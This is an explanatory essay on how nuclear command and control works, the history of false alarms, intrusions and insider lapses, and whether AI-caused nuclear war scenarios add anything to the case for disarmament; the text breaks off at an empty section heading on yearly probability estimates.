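# Nuclear weapons in arguments about AI catastrophe: do they add anything to the case for disarmament?

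## How nuclear weapons are controlled and how AI enters the argument

Nine states have nuclear weapons. People who warn about AI catastrophe bring up these weapons in two ways. Some argue that AI could cause a nuclear war. Others compare AI with nuclear weapons, either in how much harm it could do or in how governments should handle it. Many of their readers already support nuclear disarmament regardless of AI, and some critics conclude that these readers learn nothing new from the nuclear scenarios.

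Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of how a state comes to fire a nuclear weapon. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, send orders and prevent unauthorised use.

### One launch decision in the United States

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote that rule down in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024 (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The president doesn't need agreement from Congress or military advisers.

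The hardest case for the system is a surprise attack by Russian land-based missiles, which would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, laid out that half hour minute by minute, starting from the Russian launch.

At about minute 1, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket engines. The data go to the Pentagon's command centre, to Strategic Command (the part of the US military responsible for nuclear forces) and to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack. By minute 4, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, officers alert the president between minutes 4 and 9 and connect whichever advisers they can reach. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command,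 told Knight-Boyle that officers normally bring in more and more senior people before they add the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip those steps.

The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences (mainly how many Russian civilians would die), and recommends one response. Blair allows one minute for this. The president then has until about minute 17 to think. Ground radars should pick up the missiles in flight between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who decides before then does so without this second check. Radars and infrared satellites rely on different physical principles, so a fault that produces a false reading in one is less likely to produce one in the other.

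The choices are in a "black book" of prepared strike plans, inside a briefcase that a military officer carries wherever the president goes. The president can pick a plan, ask for a different one if there is time, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit", which takes perhaps half a minute. The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into a message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. The crews have the message by minute 20.

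Five two-officer crews jointly control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Each crew compares the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, enters the number of the plan and unlocks the missiles. At the set time both officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch. Two of the five votes are enough. On Blair's schedule the missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. Nobody can recall a missile or disarm it in flight. Submarines need about 15 minutes from the order, so their missiles would launch after the first explosions.

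Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead has landed. The US government calls this option "launch under attack". It exists because silos are in fixed locations that an enemy knows, and missiles still inside them when the warheads arrive may be lost.

Analysts disagree about how long the president would have to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts it at under ten minutes, and Blair's schedule gives about seven. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to get the missiles out, which leaves two or three minutes at best. Outsiders cannot check these figures against the actual procedures, which are largely secret. All of them assume a 30-minute flight. Missiles from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in half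 that time, and on Blair's schedule they would land while the president was still deliberating.

A president does not have to launch on warning. Bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may well survive an attack, so the United States could wait and still retaliate. Defenders of the option also argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president is unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack. Opponents reply that false alarms have happened, and that a president without the option would have to wait for better information.

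A nuclear war could also start outside the half-hour timetable, because a president may order a nuclear strike first, with no enemy missile in the air. The order would go through the same command centre and the same crews, but officers would have time to ask why. Kehler described to Knight-Boyle the situations in which a president might plausibly raise nuclear use first, and all of them were crises or regional wars with a nuclear-armed opponent. An AI system with no connection to the warning sensors could still affect how such a crisis went.

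Russia divides the launch codes among more people. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities* describes an exercise in October 2025 in which the president's coded order went to the defence minister, who added his own code. According to an older account, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the military's General Staff holds the launch codes and could fire without political permission. Analysts disagree about whether Russia would launch before a warhead had exploded on its soil. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes that China is building the ability to launch on warning. According to Pentagon figures listed in Erickson (2025), the Chinese system takes 90 seconds to detect a long-range missile and three to four minutes to raise the alert.

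### Always and never

Two competing requirements shape all these arrangements. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it, since an enemy who thought it could disable the arsenal with a first strike would have a reason to try. They must also never fire without that order. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a US Senate committee that this "always/never dilemma" lies at the heart of nuclear command and control. Engineers and planners refer to the two sides of the dilemma as positive and negative controls.

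To ensure that weapons "never" detonate by accident or without authorisation, US warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has experienced the spin, fall and altitude changes of its intended use, so one dropped from a truck will not explode. Some weapons have also had locks that make them unusable without a code. To ensure that weapons "always" work when ordered, the US has backup command centres, including aircraft that can take over if the Pentagon is destroyed.

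A measure that serves one requirement can undermine the other. If a president authorizes lower-ranking officers to fire, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people can then fire by mistake or on their own initiative. The Soviet Union partly adopted this approach with a system known as Dead Hand, which would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker if communications with the leadership failed.

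The launch procedure for American missile crews reflects both requirements. An officer acting alone cannot launch, because it takes two people to turn the keys. But the missiles will still launch if three of the five crews refuse, because only two crews need to vote for it. Launch on warning strongly favours "always", because it protects the land-based missiles but leaves less time to find out that the warning was wrong.

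Feaver did not think the trade-off was fixed. Earlier leaders had found improvements that helped on one side without hurting the other, and he thought the best further reforms would be those that gave the president more time. He told the senators that for decades engineers could have built a system that launched with no human involvement, but every generation of leaders had judged the idea foolhardy. Taking people out of the launch sequence therefore doesn't require modern AI, but AI might change how tempting it is to do so, or how well the people who remain in the sequence do their jobs.

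### Getting rid of the weapons, or making them safer

Disarmament here means eliminating nuclear weapons, so a state that cuts its arsenal from thousands of warheads to hundreds has not disarmed. The nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, undertook to work towards this goal. China's government endorsed the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons in a November 2025 policy paper. A month later, the Pentagon estimated that China had put missiles into about 100 new silos, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026).

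Risk reduction short of disarmament keeps the weapons but makes their mistaken or unauthorized use less likely. The standard example is taking missiles off alert, so that crews need hours or days to fire them. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted to remove first use and launch on warning from the president's options, and to build a command system that could survive an attack and then retaliate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its own safeguards with AI in mind. A government could adopt all of these proposals and still keep every warhead it has now. In the argument about AI, then, showing that nuclear weapons are dangerously easy to set off gives a reason to do something about them, but the case for abolition needs further argument.

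### What "AI" refers to

A large language model is an AI system that learns from text and produces text or code in response to input. A chatbot is a large language model that people use through conversation. It can act only through what people do with its words. An AI agent is a model with access to software tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Decision support is AI that gathers, filters or summarises information, or recommends options, for a person who decides.

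These would affect the launch sequence at different points. A chatbot on the public internet has no role in the sequence and could affect it only by influencing or helping someone who has a role or wants to break in. An agent could in principle attack computers itself. Decision support would be used within the sequence, mainly in the first 17 minutes, when officers assess the warning and the president weighs a response.

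That last use is the one militaries are exploring. US early-warning systems are already partly automatic, but Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that people still interpret what the sensors show. She describes work on software that would combine satellite and radar data or filter out false missile tracks. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks such tools could give leaders more time to decide but could also falsely warn of an attack.

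### Causing a nuclear war and resembling one

Several sources describe pathways by which AI could cause a nuclear war. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI systems could worsen leaders' mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Parke (2023) argues that using AI in nuclear weapons systems makes it more likely that "next time, nobody will stop the launch". Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* includes a less direct route, in which an incident with conventionally armed autonomous weapons escalates. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* flatly rejects the claim that AI will cause a nuclear war, at least for the near future.

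A comparison claim is a claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons in how dangerous it is, in its history or in how it should be governed. It can be true even if no AI system ever has anything to do with nuclear weapons.

The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published in May 2023. Its signatories think reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

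The word "other" shows that the sentence lists extinction from AI and nuclear war as separate risks. People sometimes read it as a warning that AI will start a nuclear war, but it does not mention AI launching a missile or misleading anyone into launching one. The signatories would be asking for exactly the same thing if the sentence gave pandemics as the only example of another risk.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) takes the comparison with nuclear war further than the statement does. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with" nuclear war, while the statement does not compare the size of the risks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, added that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI would need the same level of effort. Neither addition describes how AI could lead to a nuclear launch. Hendrycks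 described routes to disaster separately, in an email to CBS MoneyWatch. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reports that his list included AI-designed bioweapons. Some signatories may well believe that AI could bring about a nuclear war, but the statement does not assert this, so proving that a chatbot cannot launch missiles would not refute it.

Specialists who have discussed both the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons and the use of AI inside nuclear systems have found it useful to separate the two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. They judged the analogy "informative and incomplete", and concluded that the risk of AI inside nuclear systems depends heavily on which task the AI performs.

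### The question

Critics who make the redundancy argument say that nuclear weapons are already too dangerous to keep, because a false alarm, a computer intrusion or a disloyal insider could set them off without AI. They argue that these dangers already justify acting on the weapons, so a scenario in which AI sets them off adds nothing to the case against AI. This is a reply to the pathway claim; a comparison between AI and the bomb needs a separate answer. The argument's strength depends largely on marginal risk, the risk with a technology minus the risk without it, because an arsenal that is already intolerably dangerous can become more dangerous when AI is added.

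## Error, intrusion, sabotage and insiders: the dangers that exist without AI

The redundancy argument starts from the premise that mistakes, intrusions, sabotage and insiders already make nuclear weapons dangerous. The evidence is much better for mistakes than for the other three. There are minute-by-minute accounts of some false alarms. There is no public evidence that an intruder has reached a system that can launch a missile, and the best-known break-in at an American weapons site was a protest.

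### Human and technical error

Errors are unintended mistakes and malfunctions. The most worrying kind is a false warning of an attack, because the officers who monitor for attacks may have only minutes to find out that it is false.

We can judge fairly well how far each American alarm of 1979 and 1980 escalated from the level of conference call it set off. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described three levels. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and allowed the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference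 brought in the president.

In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, many of them because natural heat sources can look like rocket engines in satellite data. They held another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a second-level conference, and nobody had ever convened one at the third level.

Two of those four involved real objects. In March 1980 a Soviet training launch seemed for a while to be heading towards the United States. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the Pacific coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later said he had wondered how to use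 "the remaining four or five minutes".

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulation appeared on the live warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, causing a false alarm. NORAD could not later reproduce how the test data had crossed into the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular story that a technician put a training tape into the wrong machine, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) treats that story as a distortion.

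NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the alarm lasted six minutes. It ended because satellites and radars showed nothing, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate site so that nobody would again test software on the live system.

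In a well-known story from this period, a false alarm came even closer to reaching the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no missiles. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. The story comes from Gates's memory of what Brzezinski told him, so the one-minute margin is less certain than the times in the military's logs.

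A 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their system was sending.

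Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. By 2:27 the SAC duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, and SAC told the crews to shut the engines down but stay on board.

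At 2:31, SAC's screens again showed incoming missiles, this time 2,020 land-based ones. The Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine missiles at 2:37, and it convened a missile display conference two minutes later. NORAD judged the data false almost immediately, yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer moved up to a threat assessment conference. That triggered further precautions, including the takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57.

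On 6 June NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault came back, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again. Afterwards NORAD removed the missile numbers from its test message, and SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before sending crews to their bombers.

None of the American alarms escalated to a missile attack conference. Cross-checks between satellites and radars stopped the false ones. Hart and Goldwater added two other clues that officers noticed in June 1980: the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were being shown different attacks.

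#### The Soviet satellites and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended much more on one person. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites when his console showed a missile launched from the United States, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The alarm came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) places the alarm in the context of American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe.

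Petrov reported a false alarm. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, pieced together his reasons from later interviews. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. No radar had confirmed the launches. He had also spent weeks debugging the system's main computer, and the complete confidence it assigned to the warning made him suspicious. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had picked up reflected sunlight.

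The alarm reached the first human assessment, although the computers may also have passed it automatically to the General Staff. Chatham House concludes that it "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". That seems too strong, given what the same researchers say about Soviet procedure. Petrov reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. They also believe that Soviet forces planned to launch under attack and would not have fired on a warning alone. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the next step they describe was a preliminary command that would have prepared the system to carry a launch order. Nobody knows what the people above him would have done, but it would have taken several more mistakes to start a war.

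Accounts of the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 disagree even about what happened. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had written to Russia about it five weeks earlier, but the letter apparently never reached the radar operators. On radar, the rocket resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Even a single missile could have signalled an attack, because Russian planners thought one might begin with a high-altitude nuclear explosion to blind their radars.

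President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. If so, this is the only known alarm to have reached a leader who could order a launch. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepted that the alert activated the briefcase but had heard that the alert never reached the launch crews. Podvig doubted that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

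There were motives to exaggerate the incident. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested within two days that the briefcase story was meant to repair it. The forces that ran the warning system were also resisting a takeover by the missile forces, and an alarm showed how useful they were. But the Russian government has never released the details, so Podvig's version is based on conversations with insiders and his knowledge of how the system works. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian military maintained that the system had worked exactly as intended by stopping the alarm at the right point.

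#### Losing track of weapons

Other errors involve the weapons themselves. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. The crew thought all the plane's cruise missiles were unarmed.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different set of six missiles from the one they had first chosen. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that the crews used day to day, so the crews collected the original set, which still had its warheads. The people who opened the storage building should first have checked every missile, which takes about 45 minutes. To save time, crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check. The crew that towed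 the missiles, the chief of the ground crew and the aircrew should then have checked them too, but none of them did.

Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside. Minot had once marked the unarmed ones with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it was using a sheet of paper. After the missiles came off the bomber at Barksdale, the crew assigned to tow them followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, Kristensen writes in *The Minot Investigations*, the Air Force had lost track of the warheads for 36 hours. It relieved three senior officers and managers at the two bases.

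Nobody had ordered a strike, the aircrew on the flight did not know what they were carrying, and the sensors inside US warheads make an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely even in a crash. But four checks that look independent on paper all failed on the same day, because all four groups had come to treat the job as routine. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can therefore understate the risk that they all fail together.

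A fault at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in October 2010 threatened the opposite requirement, that the weapons must always work. For most of an hour, crews in the underground control centres lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card in one control centre's computer, which disrupted the network connecting the others. It said that it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft, and it sent teams to check the silos in person. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer whose account of the launch decision appeared earlier, was more worried that the crews would not have known about an unauthorised launch attempt during the fault. In normal conditions, a crew that notices such an attempt can try to block it.

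### Phishing and other intrusion

Intrusion, which means getting into a computer system without permission, often begins with phishing, where the attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. Phishing worked well long before AI could write the messages. In April 2011 about 530 employees of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an Energy Department research centre in Tennessee, received a fake email about staff benefits. Fifty-seven clicked on the link, and two computers became infected. That was enough for the attackers to steal some data, and the laboratory cut itself off from the internet in response.

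How much an intrusion raises the risk of nuclear war depends on which computers the attacker reaches. Every organisation that deals with nuclear weapons has an office network for email, personnel files, purchasing and shared documents, much of it connected to the internet. The systems that carry launch orders and control missiles are separate and use dedicated cables, radio links and special-purpose computers. Someone who controls an office network can read and alter documents, but cannot send a valid launch order from it.

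In July 2025, hackers breached the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that designs and maintains US warheads. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which they also used against many other organisations. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China. The Energy Department, which includes the agency, said the attack affected a very small number of its systems, and officials knew of no loss of classified information. The agency does not operate missiles or bombers and has no role in ordering or carrying out a launch. Although the intrusion is often described as a breach of America's nuclear weapons, it made no progress towards a launch on the scale used for the false alarms.

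Office intrusions can still be dangerous because they can reveal who maintains a launch system, who supplies its parts and when someone will next update its software. Isolating a system from the internet also protects it less than one might expect. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers without an internet connection, probably on a USB drive. An attacker might well begin with a contractor's email, but would still have much more to do to reach a launch system.

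Official audits give reasons to doubt that military systems would always stop such an attacker. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed several years of Pentagon security tests on new weapons. Testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons, often with simple tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO did not name the weapons, and its findings covered military systems in general, so they don't show how well a nuclear launch system would resist an attack. A 2022 GAO audit of nuclear weapons cybersecurity found that the National Nuclear Security Administration and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, including for the equipment that makes weapons parts and for the computers inside or in contact with the weapons.

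The age of the launch systems has given them some protection from intrusion. In 2016 GAO reported that a system for coordinating US nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. Such a machine is hard to attack over the internet because it was never connected. The Air Force has since replaced the disks and is replacing much else, which will mean more software and suppliers.

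In a 2017 *New York Times* article, Blair described two weaknesses closer to the weapons. In the 1990s, he wrote, the Pentagon found that outsiders could have taken control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. In response, the Navy told submarine crews to confirm any unexpected order with a second source before acting on it. After the 2010 fault in Wyoming, investigators looking for similar problems found that hackers might have been able to shut down the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles. These are the most serious public claims about US launch systems, and outsiders cannot check them. By Blair's account, the government found both weaknesses before anyone had used them.

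Even less is known about other countries' systems. In 2013 a senator asked Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. He said he did not know.

In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), the British political scientist Andrew Futter distinguishes attackers who would want to cause a launch or an explosion from those who would want to stop the weapons from working. Terrorists would be more likely to attempt the first and rival governments the second. In terms of the always/never dilemma, the first kind of attack defeats "never" and the second defeats "always". Futter worries less about a lone hacker launching a missile than about indirect effects, such as false information during a crisis, or a government that suspects its weapons have been disabled and feels pressure to act early. He recommends keeping nuclear systems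 simple and separate from everything else.

An attacker who wanted a launch could try to forge the order or to provoke a genuine one. A forged order needs valid codes in the right format, and for land-based missiles it must also convince the crews. Provoking an order means feeding false data into the warning system. The 1979 alarm shows that a convincing simulated attack can appear on the right screens, but staff can still check it against sensors that detect nothing. To succeed, an intruder would need to corrupt both the satellite and the radar data and make them match. A skilled government might manage that, but it is hard to see why it would want to provoke a nuclear attack on itself.

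### Sabotage and insiders

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling something. An insider is someone who misuses their permission to be near the weapons or their controls. The two dangers overlap because staff can do damage much more easily than strangers can.

Three peace activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in July 2012. Y-12 makes uranium parts for warheads and stores most of the US supply of weapons-grade uranium. The activists cut through several fences in the dark and reached the outside wall of the storage building, where they painted slogans, threw blood and chipped at the concrete with a hammer. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a security camera had been broken for months, and that guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. A court convicted the three of sabotage, but an appeals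 court overturned the conviction in 2015 because they had not meant to interfere with national defence.

The intruders at Y-12 did not get inside the building, and there were no missiles to launch if they had. A better-equipped group might have wanted the uranium there for a bomb of its own, which is a serious danger but a different one from the misuse of an existing arsenal. The intrusion is evidence about how well guards protect nuclear sites, but not about whether an intruder could start a war from one.

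Insiders are harder to guard against than intruders. Since the 1960s the US military has vetted them through what it now calls the Personnel Reliability Program, which covers anyone who handles nuclear weapons, guards them closely or works in the systems that control them. Candidates need a security clearance, a check of their medical and personnel records and an interview with the officer who certifies them. After certification, supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report anything that might affect a person's judgement, from heavy drinking or debt to a new prescription, and a commander can remove the person from nuclear duty the same day.

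The program therefore looks for every kind of unreliability, not just disloyalty. Herbert Abrams, a physician who studied it, found that during the later Cold War it covered around 100,000 people at its largest and removed several per cent of them in a typical year. It was catching thousands of people who should not have been near the weapons, but all of them had already passed the first screening.

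Certification has not guaranteed good conduct among missile crews. In 2013 the Air Force took 17 officers at Minot off launch duty after a poor inspection, and it admitted that crews elsewhere had left a blast door open while one of the two officers slept. Early in 2014 investigators looking into drug use found text messages with answers to a monthly proficiency test. They implicated more than 90 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in cheating or knowing about it. After a 2016 drug investigation at F.E. Warren, 14 airmen from units that guarded the missiles were punished, some of them for taking LSD off duty.

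The defence secretary ordered reviews of the whole nuclear force. An Independent Review Team visited 13 Navy and Air Force sites to look for failings in leadership, morale and procedure. Maintenance crews at the three missile bases had been sharing a single set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent to one another by FedEx. Many of the officers who cheated said they had felt pressure to score 100 per cent on tests where 90 was a pass. None of these lapses involved an attempt to launch a weapon, but they weaken the assumption that the people at the end of the launch sequence will be alert and well trained when needed.

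A missile officer who wanted to start a war would need a crewmate, another crew and the codes that come with a presidential order. An insider with access to secrets can do more damage alone. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the keys to Navy codes to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, which allowed Soviet intelligence to read many American naval messages. He held a high security clearance for much of that time. His betrayal gave him no means to start a war, but it might have reduced the United States' ability to fight if war had broken out.

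An outsider can also put pressure on insiders. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, warn that an adversary could use commercial data to identify people with nuclear duties and deceive or extort them.

The president is outside the Personnel Reliability Program. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty in 1973, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force withdrew him from training and later discharged him. An irrational or reckless president is arguably the most dangerous insider, because no code or second vote can block the order. Officers could refuse an order they considered illegal, but the system is designed to carry out orders quickly.

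### How close did any of this come to war?

Safeguards around nuclear weapons fail often, and officials did not dispute this even at the time. After the false alarms of June 1980, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alarm, and told him to rely on the "human safeguards". People disagree about how close those human safeguards came to failing.

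Official investigations of the June 1980 false warnings disagreed about how dangerous they had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war. The machines had produced bad data, but people had recognised it within minutes. The senators thought it sensible to have sent crews to their bombers, because aircraft on the ground would have had very little time to escape. Senior leaders would still have had to make many more decisions before the United States launched an attack. GAO, Congress's auditor, stated in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, a GAO witness told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

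The senators are right about how many steps remained. No one woke the president for a missile attack conference, no launch order existed, and the bombers stayed on the ground. But Podvig argues convincingly that the human part of the system worked less well than they claimed. The officers had direct access to satellite and radar data that showed no attack, and NORAD had told them so by 2:28. The alert still lasted until 2:58, longer than a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference after everyone had concluded that the data were false. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for this, while the senators accepted the official one, that the conference was a way of closing the incident. On 6 June, when NORAD already knew about the fault, SAC sent its crews to the aircraft again and took 13 minutes to stand them down after the Pentagon had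 ended its conference. Podvig thinks the officers were following checklists written on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute.

Some of the disagreement is about what the same fault would have done in worse circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome might have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if a crisis had already put officers on edge. The senators raised a similar concern when they asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack during the confusion. US-Soviet relations were bad in June 1980 because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, but the two countries were not in a military confrontation. The sensors also showed no sign of an attack, and the false numbers would have been harder to dismiss if a radar had been tracking something real.

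None of these alarms led to war, which is some evidence that the safeguards are strong, since weak ones would probably have failed by now. But the evidence is limited, because after a failure there might be nobody left to compile the list, and because a few dozen serious alarms are too few to show whether the safeguards fail once in a hundred alarms or once in ten thousand. Estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war differ widely for much the same reason.

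American investigators could at least study their own side, but an alert in one country is also a warning sign to the other. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see US bombers preparing to take off, go on alert themselves and set off a chain reaction. The official who answered would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

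## Whether these dangers justify disarmament

According to the redundancy argument, false alarms and security lapses are reason enough to get rid of nuclear weapons. Two former US defence secretaries, who knew these dangers from their time in office, disagreed about that. Robert McNamara, who served during the Cuban missile crisis, came to believe that keeping the weapons indefinitely "will destroy nations". James Schlesinger, who served in the 1970s, expected the United States to need nuclear deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate) "more or less in perpetuity".

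### From accidents to abolition

The argument that accidents justify abolition has four premises:

1. In every year that nuclear weapons exist, there is some probability that somebody will use them by mistake or without authorisation.
2. Over enough years, that probability adds up to near certainty.
3. The harm would be intolerable.
4. Only eliminating the weapons removes the probability.

The South African diplomat Xolisa Mabhongo, who presided over a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons in late 2026, made the same argument. He said the idea of keeping the weapons forever and never using them, by design or by accident, "defies credibility", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

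The claim about near certainty is a piece of mathematics. If the probability of nuclear use in one year is p, the probability of getting through that year safely is 1 − p. If p stays the same every year, the probability of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one use in n years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly probability (p) | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
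| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares the cumulative risk of nuclear use to that of a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight and will more likely than not have one within 100 flights. The chance of nuclear use exceeds 50% after 69 years if the annual risk is 1%, and after 693 years if it is 0.1%.

The total approaches certainty only if p does not keep falling. If p started at 1% and halved every ten years, the risk over all future time would be about 14%. Uncertainty about p also lowers the total. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the risk over a century is 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be 1%, because in half of the cases nothing ever happens.

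Abolitionists don't really need to show that nuclear war is almost certain eventually, though. Most people would find a 10% chance of nuclear war within a century intolerable if they thought there was a reasonable way to avoid it. The likelihood of war over a period like that matters more to the argument than whether war becomes almost certain given unlimited time.

### Estimates of the yearly probability

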